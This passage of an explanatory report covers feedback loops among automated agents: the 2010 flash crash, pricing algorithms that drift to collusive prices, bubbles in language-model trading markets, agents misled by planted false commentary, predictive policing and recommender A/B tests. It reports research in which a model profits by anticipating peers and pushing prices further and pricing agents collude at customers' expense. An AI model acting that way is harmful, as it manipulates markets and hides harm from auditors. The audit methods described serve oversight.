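| Third | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Hardest | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, the newer models left the price near 0.5 in 66% of markets. Someone who saw only that price could not tell whether the traders knew nothing or had all the necessary information between them and had failed to combine it. A price near the truth can mislead too. The least capable teams ended near 0.75 in both of the harder versions, although the correct value was 1 in the third version and 0 in the other. Judged on the third version alone, they would have seemed better at reasoning than the strongest January teams, whose prices stayed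 near 0.5.

Markets with nine turns were no more accurate than markets with three, and letting the traders post public comments made no detectable difference. Human traders also have limits. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. He also cites a field experiment in which researchers moved prices at random in 817 prediction markets. The effect was still detectable 60 days later, so other traders had not fully reversed price changes that contained no information.

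### Volume mistaken for liquidity in the flash crash

Traders also watch volume, the number of shares or contracts that change hands. High volume may mean that a market is liquid, so that a trader can sell a large amount without moving the price much. It may also mean that a few traders are passing the same contracts back and forth.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares that it owned. The order was too large to sell at once, so the company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this rule from the joint report of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

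This rule is sensible if volume comes from outside, because the program then sells quickly in a busy market and slowly in a quiet one. But its own sales add to the volume, and so does every resale of the contracts it has sold. If each contract changes hands *h* more times within a minute, then

volume this minute = other trading + 0.09 × (1 + *h*) × volume last minute

The feedback strength is 0.09 × (1 + *h*), where *h* is the number of times each contract is resold. If other trading comes to 20,000 contracts a minute and there are no resales, the program settles at about 2,000 contracts a minute and finishes in 38 minutes. With five resales per contract and the same level of other trading, it settles at about 3,900 a minute and finishes in 19 minutes, although no more investors want to own the contracts. With more than about ten resales, the feedback strength exceeds 1 and the program keeps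 speeding up. A human seller might have slowed down as the price fell, but the program ignored price.

Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts but would not hold many. Kirilenko and colleagues identified the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building large positions. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. As prices fell, they began to trade heavily with one another, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

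By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had recovered almost all its losses. Some investors had already sold shares at very low prices through stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price drops to a set level, regardless of what caused the drop. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

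#### What remains in dispute

It is uncertain how much of the crash this feedback explains. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, most of them before the burst that the regulators measured. Because the program targeted 9% of trading volume, the 27,000 contracts in that burst would have raised its target by only about 2,400. Fast traders were also active earlier, but nobody can observe how fast the program would have sold without them.

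Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' findings had not convinced everyone in the business, and suggested that the hot-potato trading might be a distraction. Kirilenko and colleagues describe several other disagreements. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half its sell orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. They also argued that the link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, which would have kept buyers in one market from supporting prices in the other.

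The role of the fast traders is also contested. An early draft of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that they did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The published version puts more weight on the finding that their trading pattern did not change as prices fell. These findings are compatible, because the same pattern can do little harm on a normal day but deepen a fall when one seller is unloading far more than the fast traders are willing to hold. On the three days before the crash, when the fast traders were net buyers in a given second, prices rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following 20, so their trades contained real short-term information.

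WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that regulators learned from the crash that high volume does not make a market liquid. A program could have looked instead at the orders waiting to buy, which had nearly disappeared while volume was high. But traders can move that signal too. Markets Media's *looking for market manipulation amid high volatility* describes a trader named Sarao who cancelled about 99.7% of his orders before they executed, compared with about 49% for similar traders. At times his orders made up 40% of the visible orders on one side of the market. An agent that took them for real supply would have been misled even if it ignored volume.

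### Two sellers that leave each other out

Sellers can make a similar mistake when they learn what to charge by trying out prices. Suppose two sellers offer similar products and have no costs. The number of units each sells per day is

100 − 2 × own price + rival's price

A seller that raises its price by 1 loses two sales if its rival does nothing, but only one if the rival raises its price by 1 too. A seller that knew this formula would earn the most by charging (100 + rival's price)/4. If both did this, each would charge 33.3 and earn 2,222 a day. If they acted as a single monopolist, each would charge 50 and earn 2,500 a day.

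Now suppose that each seller fits a model of demand that contains only its own price. If the two prices always move together, each seller loses one sale for every increase of 1 in its price, so it fits the line 100 − price and concludes that its best price is 50. The line predicts its sales perfectly, but the conclusion is false, because a seller that cut its price to 37.5 while its rival stayed at 50 would earn about 2,813 a day instead of 2,500. The seller has mistaken the effect of its rival's price increases for customer loyalty.

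If the sellers instead vary their prices independently, the effects of the rival's changes average out and each seller finds the true slope of −2. Each seller's fitted model then gives the best response to its rival's average price. Prices fall from 50 to 37.5, then to 34.4 and 33.6, and approach 33.3.

Cases in between depend on the correlation *r* between the two prices. If both vary by the same amount, the fitted slope is −(2 − *r*). The fitted line passes through the average price *P* and average sales of 100 − *P*, so the price that seems best is

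(100 − *P* + (2 − *r*)*P*) / (2(2 − *r*))

The sellers stop adjusting when this equals *P*, which happens at *P* = 100/(3 − *r*).

| Correlation of prices | Fitted slope | Final price | Profit of each seller | What one seller could earn by changing its price alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 40 | 2,400 | 2,450 |
| 0.9 | −1.1 | 47.6 | 2,494 | 2,724 |
| 1 | −1 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,813 |

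The sellers' mistake raises their profits at their customers' expense, so an auditor who looked only at profits would conclude that the pricing agents were working well.

Two copies of the same agent could move their prices together if they start from the same price and run their trials on the same schedule. Even when their trials are independent, keeping old data can mislead them. Suppose each seller independently tries prices 2 above and 2 below 50, then does the same around 37.5. Within each period, the slope of demand is −2. But if a seller pools the two periods, most of the price variation in its data comes from the drop that both sellers made together, so it estimates a slope of about −1.09 and raises its price to 47.6. To avoid this error, it should compare only prices that it tried in the same period.

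Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) studied sellers of this kind in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*. Depending on what the sellers knew and how they estimated demand, prices could converge to the competitive level, the joint-monopoly level, or many other points that depended on where they started. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) gave the sellers a standard algorithm for choosing which price to try next. The sellers ended up near the competitive price when random variation in sales was large compared with the effect of price. When each trial gave a clear result, the sellers' trials became correlated and the error raised prices, in some cases to the joint-monopoly level.

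Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) found in *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* that the outcome depends heavily on which learning algorithm the sellers use, and that giving both sellers the same one can make high prices more likely. On trading algorithms, Galanis cites simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which AI speculators learned to collude, and experiments by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which algorithmic market makers struggled to learn competitive prices. An auditor cannot tell from high prices alone whether agents have left their rivals out of their models or have learned that undercutting is unprofitable. To check for the first cause, the auditor can hold one seller's price fixed while the other runs its trials. If the fitted slope changes from −1 to −2, the earlier estimate included the rival's reactions.

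### Bubbles among language-model traders

Unlike the two sellers, which follow a rule we gave them, language-model traders choose how to read prices. Saxena and colleagues had such traders buy and sell an asset worth 60, and counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. In markets of six identical agents, o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. With Qwen3-14B, the price peaked at about 920 on average.

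The price can rise far above 60 without the agents misreading it. If every agent expects the price to be 60 + *c* × 1.05^*t*, where *c* is any positive number and *t* is the round, that expectation comes true, and the agents make no forecasting errors until the price reaches the experiment's hidden cap on forecasts. Saxena and colleagues therefore tested whether the part of the price above 60 grew by more than 5% a round, and whether agents' forecasts were biased. Growth was significantly faster than 5% in 95% of Qwen3-14B's bubbles, and 75% of its agents made biased forecasts. For o3 the figures were 17% and 22%, so its bubbles were closer to a shared expectation that came true.

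Better reasoning did not steadily reduce bubbles. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode, its bubbles disappeared. Their explanation is that an agent needs some skill to project an accelerating trend, but a more capable agent calculates that the asset is worth 60 and uses that value. On this account, bubbles come from models of intermediate ability that are also willing to make bold forecasts.

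Capable agents did not reliably stabilise a mixed market. The researchers ran 50 markets, each with six different models. Only two of the models, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves, yet a bubble formed in about half of the mixed markets. In 12% of runs, the first 25 rounds were fairly calm and the bubble came later, so a short trial of the same agents could have looked safe.

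GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which both turned to following trends among five Qwen3-14B agents, had opposite effects on the market.

| Sixth agent, alongside five Qwen3-14B agents | Rounds for the bubble to form | Rounds for the price to halve after the peak | Sixth agent's points per round | Average points of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320.1 | 405.8 |
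| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 535.5 | 387.9 |

GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, blending the trend with the asset's underlying value. This slowed the bubble, but GPT-5 Mini earned less than its peers. Gemini 3 Flash soon began to reason about what the other agents would forecast. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. An agent that recognizes that its peers are moving the price may therefore profit by pushing it further. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an unfair advantage, because it sometimes referred to the market's price equation, which wasn't in its instructions and which it had probably learned in training.

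Saxena and colleagues' agents only made forecasts. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had agents submit buy and sell orders for an asset worth 14. They tested 14 models, usually with 20 copies of one model in each market. The agents based their forecasts disproportionately on recent returns, and their trades followed their forecasts more closely than those of human investors typically do. When buy orders outnumbered sell orders, the price tended to rise in the next period. These steps form a complete feedback loop, in which past prices shape forecasts, forecasts shape orders, and orders move the next price.

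Not all experiments find this. Galanis cites work by Henning and colleagues in which language-model traders kept prices near the asset's value, in a setting where people regularly produce bubbles. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, instructions that targeted particular biases could make bubbles larger or smaller, so the result depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### Errors that many agents share

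Agents that share training data, habits of reasoning or a source of information can also push a price the wrong way together without misreading one another. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate each agent's trade into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between the asset's true value and its price. The residual is everything else, such as a response to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. It may be sensible, but it does not depend on the gap.

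As with forecasting errors, averaging over many agents removes only the part of the residuals that they do not share. Suppose that each residual has variance *σ*² and that the average correlation between two agents' residuals is *ρ*. The average residual of *N* agents then has variance

*ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N*

Only the second term shrinks as *N* grows. Ross and colleagues call the first term the floor. They estimated it at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

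| Number of agents | Variance if residuals were independent | Variance with the estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

By this measure, even an unlimited number of agents is worth only about two independent ones.

To estimate the correlation, the researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model for each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared the residuals, which were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, so an operator that buys models from several companies may gain less independence than it expects.

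The link with capability is less certain than it looks, because the 21 pairs are not independent evidence. They come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. Averaging five answers also removes much of each model's randomness, which makes the models look more alike than their individual answers would. In a live market, each agent normally acts on a single answer.

Correlated behaviour did no harm when the agents had sound information. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which the asset's value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Agents received a noisy estimate of this value and traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The price tracked the value more closely as language models replaced the random traders. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69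 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but did worst because it traded more cautiously when the price differed from its estimate.

The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary in every round. Eight messages claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, the average error rose to five to seven times the error with only random traders. 42% of Sonnet's trades, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's moved the price towards the true value, whereas all of their trades had done so with neutral commentary.

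The variance formula understates this danger because it describes residuals that average to zero over time. False commentary that is always biased in the same direction shifts that average, so adding more agents brings the price closer to the wrong value.

### Telling a shared error from a misread peer

Ross and colleagues' results can all be explained without any agent mistaking a peer's trade for news. In the first experiment, no agent could affect what another saw. In the second, each agent read the false commentary directly and would have misjudged the asset's value even if it had been the only trader. The bubbles in Saxena and colleagues' markets are better evidence that agents misread their peers, because nothing outside the market changed and the agents were extrapolating from prices that their own forecasts had produced. But those bubbles also arose partly because the agents extrapolated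 in similar ways.

Agents misled by the same false source can look the same from outside as agents misled by each other's trades. Suppose an asset is worth 100 and five agents have driven its price down to 75. All five may have read the same false report. Or one may have read it and sold, and the other four may have taken the falling price as evidence that something was wrong. In both cases, the agents are wrong by the same amount and their trades are correlated.

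An operator can distinguish these cases by copying each agent at the moment of decision, removing the price history and asking the copy what the asset is worth. If all five copies still answer 75, the agents share a false source. If only one does and the others return to 100, those four agents were relying on the price. The operator must also remove any notes the agents wrote after seeing the price, because the notes could preserve conclusions drawn from it. Ouyang and Sui's agents, for example, carried two files of plans and observations from round to round.

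If the agents share a false source, the operator has to correct or replace it, and hiding the price will not help. If they are relying on one another's trades, correcting the one agent that read the report may not be enough, because the other four can still treat the price of 75, which they helped create, as evidence.

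## Learning preferences from data that recommenders produced

A recommender, the software that chooses which films, products or posts to show a user, can only learn how users respond to what it shows them. A trader, by contrast, can see a market price without trading. If a recommender shows someone a drama and the person watches it, it infers that this user likes drama and shows more of it. The user may prefer science fiction, but the system's log will contain no sign of that if it never offers any. Users' preferences are the outside signal, and the recommender's choices determine which parts of that signal are logged. The same loop could form among language-model agents that follow recommendation counts.

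### Patrols that create their own records

Software that uses crime records to decide where to send police has the same problem in a simpler form. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model one officer who covers two areas, A and B, and should divide patrols between them in proportion to crime. An urn holds one ball for each past crime record, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

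Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, but 90% of the balls are for A. The officer goes to A on 90% of days, so about 90% of new records come from A, just as the software predicted. If 30% of the balls were for A, the new records would match the software's prediction equally well. In the long run, the share of balls for A settles at a random level, and the probability of each level depends only on the balls in the urn at the start.

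Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the model send a growing share of patrols to the area with the higher rate. When the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of new records is always a little higher than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps growing towards 100%.

Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the records. The chance of discarding a record equals the share of patrols that went to its area. With 90% of patrols in A, they discard 90% of A's records and 10% of B's. If the crime rates are *a* and *b*, the records they keep are in the ratio

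(0.9 × *a* × 0.1) : (0.1 × *b* × 0.9) = *a* : *b*

The patrol shares cancel out. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, patrols now settle at 48% for A and 52% for B. An operator could also keep every record and weight it in inverse proportion to its area's share of patrols. Both methods require a log of where the patrols went, but they change only the data that goes into the software, so they work even if the operator can't alter the software itself.

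Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, so including them limits the error but doesn't remove it. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, a proportional split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first area. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent all patrols there. If the model gives residents' reports equal weight, its formula implies a share of 59.9%. With the correction, patrols approached the proportional split in both cases.

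The correction assumes that officers who visit an area discover crime at its true rate. The Oakland data give some reason to doubt this, because one area had 609 past incidents on record and another had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. Discarding records can offset the effect of where future patrols go, but it can't correct for officers overlooking in one area what they would record in another.

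### Whether the loop makes users more alike

Recommenders have many items and users, so the loop can also affect how similar users' choices become. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Each round, ten new items appeared and each user chose one item, based on taste and the item's position in the recommendations. A user would choose the tenth-ranked item over the first only if they expected to like it more than six times as much.

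The researchers compared the overlap in similar users' choices with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should end up with similar items. When an algorithm learned from the data only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. When it retrained every round, overlap rose above the ideal and kept rising, but users did not like their choices correspondingly more. This happened with all four realistic algorithms, and the users whose choices had converged most tended to get less out of the system.

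Retraining also gives an algorithm more data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) makes a stricter comparison, between a model that learned from ratings of its own recommendations and the same kind of model that learned from ratings of randomly chosen items. Feedback made users' recommendations more alike in a simulation based on real film ratings, but less alike in the paper's version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation. An auditor who finds that users' choices are converging therefore can't assume that feedback is the cause, because the model may instead describe users too crudely to tell them apart.

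Feedback can also distort tests of new algorithms. Chaney and colleagues point out that tests on old data favour algorithms that resemble the one that was running when users produced the data. They advise operators to log what the system recommended as well as what users did.

### Inverting the loop from one table of ratings

Many datasets have no such log. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to recover users' true preferences from a table of ratings alone. In their model, the observed ratings are the true ratings plus the recommendations that users accepted. The recommender calculates how similar items are from the observed ratings, then suggests items like those a user already rates highly. Accepted suggestions enter the table and affect the next round of recommendations.

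A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits such a table into patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like horror and dislike romance. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value. After the researchers standardise the ratings, feedback in their model changes the strengths but not the patterns. If a pattern's true strength is *t*, its observed strength is

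*s* = *t* + *αt*³ + *α*²*t*⁵ + … = *t*/(1 − *αt*²)

where *α* is between 0 and 1 and reflects how often users accept recommendations. The feedback strength here is *αt*², so strong patterns grow proportionally more than weak ones. Solving for *t* gives the correction:

*t* = −1/(2*αs*) + √(1/(4*α*²*s*²) + 1/*α*)

With *α* = 1, observed strengths of 2 and 0.5 become about 0.78 and 0.41. The ratio between them falls from 4 to less than 2, because recommendations account for 61% of the stronger pattern and 17% of the weaker one.

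This answer depends heavily on *α*, which cannot be determined from the table. With *α* = 0.1, the corrected strengths are 1.53 and 0.49, a more than threefold gap. The researchers set *α* to 1 for all their real data because this separated recommended items from others most clearly. But even if a table came from a site without a recommender, the formula with *α* = 1 would shrink a true strength of 2 to 0.78.

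The sum is finite only if *αt*² is below 1, meaning each round of recommendations adds less than the one before. Sinha and colleagues describe this as assuming that the recommender's effects cannot dominate. The formula can't be used to check this assumption, because with *α* = 1 it always returns a true strength below 1. Even an observed strength of 100 becomes 0.995. If there were a runaway feedback loop, as there was with the patrols, the corrected figures would still imply a feedback strength below 1.

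The researchers tested the method on real data by comparing the corrected ratings with the observed ones. They calculated the share of ratings that clearly departed from a straight-line relationship between the two, and treated it as the share that recommendations had affected.

| Ratings | Feedback on the site | Share apparently affected |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes) | None | 4–5% |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | None | 11% |
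| MusicLab, download counts visible | Other listeners' choices | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens (films), three datasets | Recommender | 28–38% |
| Beer and wine, three sites | Unclear | 15–22% |

Sites with recommenders scored highest, as they should. The MusicLab comparison is also encouraging, because both versions offered the same number of songs and differed in whether listeners could see download counts. But the beer and wine scores surprised the researchers, who suspected that features such as a wine's age or a beer's strength made people's ratings agree. Shared tastes can look like feedback, as they do when an auditor compares groups of agents. A high score justifies looking for a log of recommendations, but the corrected ratings are too uncertain to replace that log.

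### Adjusting for the chance of being shown

An operator that still runs its recommender can record how likely the system was to show each item. Krauth and colleagues use these probabilities in their method, causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL). In their causal diagram, past ratings affect the next recommendations only through the model's current estimates of users' preferences. Given those estimates, chance determines what each user sees, much as in an experiment.

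CAFL therefore begins by weighting each rating by 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the system would show that item to that user, given its estimates at the time. Suppose those estimates lead a system to show a drama 90% of the time and a science-fiction film 10% of the time. Out of 100 recommendations, about 90 are dramas, each weighted by 1/0.9, and about 10 are science fiction, each weighted by 1/0.1. Each genre then counts as 100 ratings. This applies the weighted version of the patrol correction to every combination of user and item.

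The operator needs to know more than which items appeared:

- It needs the probability of each recommendation under the version of the model that made it. If it has only a list of displayed items, it must estimate these probabilities, which adds error.
- Every item must have had some chance of reaching each user. A system that always shows its top-ranked item gives the others a probability of zero, and no weighting can recover ratings that nobody gave.
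- If the system never shows a user the same item twice, an item's probability drops to zero once it has appeared. CAFL fills the gap with ratings from times when the item could have appeared, which works only if users' responses stay the same over time.
- Showing an item to one user must not change what other users think of it in the same round. Visible download counts could violate this condition if they update quickly.

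In simulations, CAFL predicted ratings better than an uncorrected model, though a model that learned from randomly chosen items usually did better still. In a test with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.82. An earlier correction, which had to estimate each item's overall chance of being seen, reached 1.90.

That test was favourable because nearly half of the initial recommendations came from outside the 100 top-ranked items, even though each of those 100 was ten times as likely to appear as each of the other 900. A commercial system may show lower-ranked items far less often. If an item has a 1% chance of appearing, each of its ratings gets a weight of 100, so a few unusual users can distort the estimate. An operator who wants to use this method later should start showing some items at random now and log the probability of each item being shown.

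### When two algorithms learn from one log

Companies usually choose between recommenders with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of two algorithms and compares the results. Both algorithms often keep learning from a shared log during the test, so each one's performance depends partly on data that the other generated. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

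A simplified version of their model shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose one algorithm, the explorer, often tries unfamiliar items, and the other, the exploiter, always shows what has done best so far. Before any learning, the explorer gets 8 clicks per 100 recommendations and the exploiter gets 10. Learning from the data would add 6 clicks to either algorithm if everyone used the explorer, but only 2 if everyone used the exploiter. If each ran alone, the explorer would therefore get 14 clicks and the exploiter 12.

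In a test that gives each algorithm half the users, the shared log contains half of each kind of data and adds 3 + 1 = 4 clicks to each algorithm's total. The explorer gets 12 clicks and the exploiter 14, so the company picks the worse algorithm. The exploiter gets more because it benefits from experiments that reduce only the explorer's clicks.

Brennan and colleagues found field evidence that data leaks between algorithms in this way when they analysed a test on a large recommender with millions of users. The test introduced a new algorithm in 25% of countries to promote recently published content. The other countries kept the old algorithm, but viewing of recent content rose more where users' tastes overlapped more with those in the test countries. Within the test countries, overlap made almost no difference. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is not fully rigorous, because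 it is a correlation between countries, and countries with similar tastes may also follow similar trends. But a common trend would probably have appeared in the test countries too.

#### Four ways to separate the data

The most direct remedy is data diversion, in which each algorithm learns only from its own users. Joint splitting also divides the items, so each algorithm's users can see only half the catalogue. Clustering assigns each group of similar users, such as those in one country, to a single algorithm. Both algorithms still train on the common log, but most of the data relevant to a user comes from that user's group. Weighted training also uses the common log, but gives each observation more weight in the model whose algorithm was more likely to produce it.

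The table applies these designs to the example, where the explorer's true lead is 2 clicks. For clustering, it assumes that 80% of what is useful to a user comes from that user's cluster.

| Design | Explorer's measured lead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Common log | −2 | May pick the wrong algorithm |
| Data diversion | 0 | Less training data, which may hurt one algorithm more |
| Joint splitting | 0, if a smaller catalogue hurts both equally | Less training data and fewer items for users |
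| Clustering | 1.2 | Much less precise, and needs good clusters |
| Weighted training | Depends on how far the two algorithms' data overlap | Two models to train, plus a third to set the weights |

Data diversion fails here because it halves the data for both algorithms, and the explorer relies more on its data. This gets worse when a new algorithm starts with only a small share of users. An operator can make the comparison fairer by giving the two algorithms equal groups of users and leaving everyone else out of the test, but both still learn from less data than they would after a full launch.

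The ranking in the table doesn't hold in general. In Brennan and colleagues' simulation, with 100 users and 1,000 items, joint splitting removed the most bias and clustering the least. Clustering avoided the bias that having less data introduces, but its results varied more. The researchers roughly estimate that random error grows with the square root of the number of users per cluster, so clusters of 100 users would make it about ten times as large as with one user per cluster.

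#### Weighted training and false alarms

Si (2024) developed the weighted method in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*. A separate model estimates the probability that an observation came from the new algorithm's users. If the groups are of equal size and 75% of the recommendations of a certain kind of video came from the new algorithm, all observations of that kind of video get a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 in the new algorithm's model and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 in the old one's. If both algorithms recommend a video equally often, its observations get a weight of 1 in both models, so both models use them in full.

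In Si's simulation, two algorithms differed slightly in how much they favoured videos that users watch to the end. Each test had 1.28 million users, and Si ran 100 tests with each method. The table gives results for the difference in the share of short videos shown. A false alarm is a statistically significant difference between two identical algorithms and should occur in 5% of tests.

| Method | Bias (percentage points) | Standard deviation between tests (percentage points) | False alarms |
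|---|---|---|---|
| Common log | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining during the test | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Data diversion | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted training | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Data diversion and weighted training nearly removed the bias but produced many false alarms. The usual significance calculation treats users as independent, but all users in a group depend on the same model. Chance drift in that model shifts every result in the group, and adding users does not average it out. False alarms were less common for viewing time, at 9% with weighted training and 65% with data diversion. Operators using either method should first run several tests with identical algorithms to see how much the results vary.

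The common log produced few false alarms because two identical algorithms generate the same kind of data, so mixing their data does no harm. A company could therefore pass this standard check and still get the most biased result when it compares two different algorithms.

### When the comparison still picks the better algorithm

A company may not be willing to pay to separate the data, and often it only needs to know which algorithm is better, not by how much. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) worked out when a company can still identify the better algorithm from a shared log. They studied algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with unknown average payoffs. An algorithm's regret is how much less it earns than if it had always chosen the best option.

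They found that whether the test picks the better algorithm depends on why the other one is worse. If the worse algorithm explores too much, it still does so when the two share a log, and its results still suffer, so the test picks the right winner. If it explores too little, its competitor's data makes up for the missing exploration, and the test picks the wrong one.

The main example of too little exploration is the greedy algorithm, which always chooses the option with the best average so far. A few unlucky early results can make it abandon the best option permanently, so when it runs alone, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When it shares a log with a standard algorithm that explores enough, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs. The other algorithm's regret keeps growing because it continues to explore. The greedy algorithm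 therefore performs better in the test, although it would do far worse if the company used it for all users.

Li and colleagues proved these results for particular algorithms and supported them with simulations, not field data. They also assume that the options' payoffs never change, though real users' tastes change over time.

Companies can check for a reversed result as they gradually move users to a new algorithm. If the apparent winner is better, average results across all users should improve as its share of users grows. In the earlier example, the exploiter appears to lead by 2 clicks at every stage. Yet as its share rises from 10% to 90%, the overall average falls from 13.8 clicks to 12.2, because the log contains less of the explorer's data. Li and colleagues recommend treating such a fall as a warning.

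The overall average can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a seasonal drop in demand. To rule these out, an operator can try different shares at the same time in countries whose users have little in common. Even if the average doesn't fall, that doesn't prove the greedy algorithm is safe, because a little exploration may be enough to support it. Its weakness would then show only when the explorer has almost no users left.

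## Combining reports from agents that share sources

Agents also send one another written reports, and an agent that receives several has to decide how much weight to give their agreement. The three analysts who relied on one credit-rating report had only one piece of evidence among them. But when agents make their own mistakes in reading a shared source, further reports can add information, and a formula gives the amount.

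### The effective number of reports

Bara models this situation with two kinds of error. The source differs from the truth by an error with variance *σ*², and each agent misreads the source by an error of its own with variance *ν*². A single report therefore has an error variance of *v* = *σ*² + *ν*². If the agents' misreadings are independent, the average of *n* reports has an error variance of

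*σ*² + *ν*²/*n*

Let *ρ* = *σ*²/*v*, which is the share of a report's error variance that comes from the source, and also the correlation between the errors of two reports. The variance of the average then has the same form as it had for the traders' residuals, *ρv* + (1 − *ρ*)*v*/*n*, and equals

*v* × (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1))/*n*

The average of *m* independent reports would have a variance of *v*/*m*. The two are equal when

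*m* = *n*/(1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1))

This *m* is the effective sample size, the number of independent reports that would be as informative as the *n* correlated ones. With 32 reports and a correlation of 0.7, *m* is 32/(1 + 0.7 × 31) = 32/22.7, or about 1.4.

| Number of reports | Worth if *ρ* = 0 | Worth if *ρ* = 0.33 | Worth if *ρ* = 0.7 | Worth if *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
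| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 32 | 32 | 2.8 | 1.41 | 1 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.0 | 1.43 | 1 |

When *ρ* is 1, ten reports carry only as much information as one, because every agent passes on the source without adding any error of its own. When *ρ* is below 1, extra reports add a little information, but all the reports together equal at most 1/*ρ* independent observations. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula to correct for respondents who resemble one another. The formula is exact if the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large and equally correlated, and approximate otherwise.

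### People who count one source several times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people allow for a shared source when they know exactly how it enters each report. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced a noisy estimate, such as 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these four numbers. The other group saw the first number and three reports that each averaged it with one of the other numbers, giving 12, 10.5, 11 and 6.

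The second group could work out the original numbers, since 10.5 is halfway between 12 and 9. Both groups had the same information, so the best answer for both was 7.75, the average of the original numbers. Averaging the reports instead gives 9.9, because every report includes the 12.

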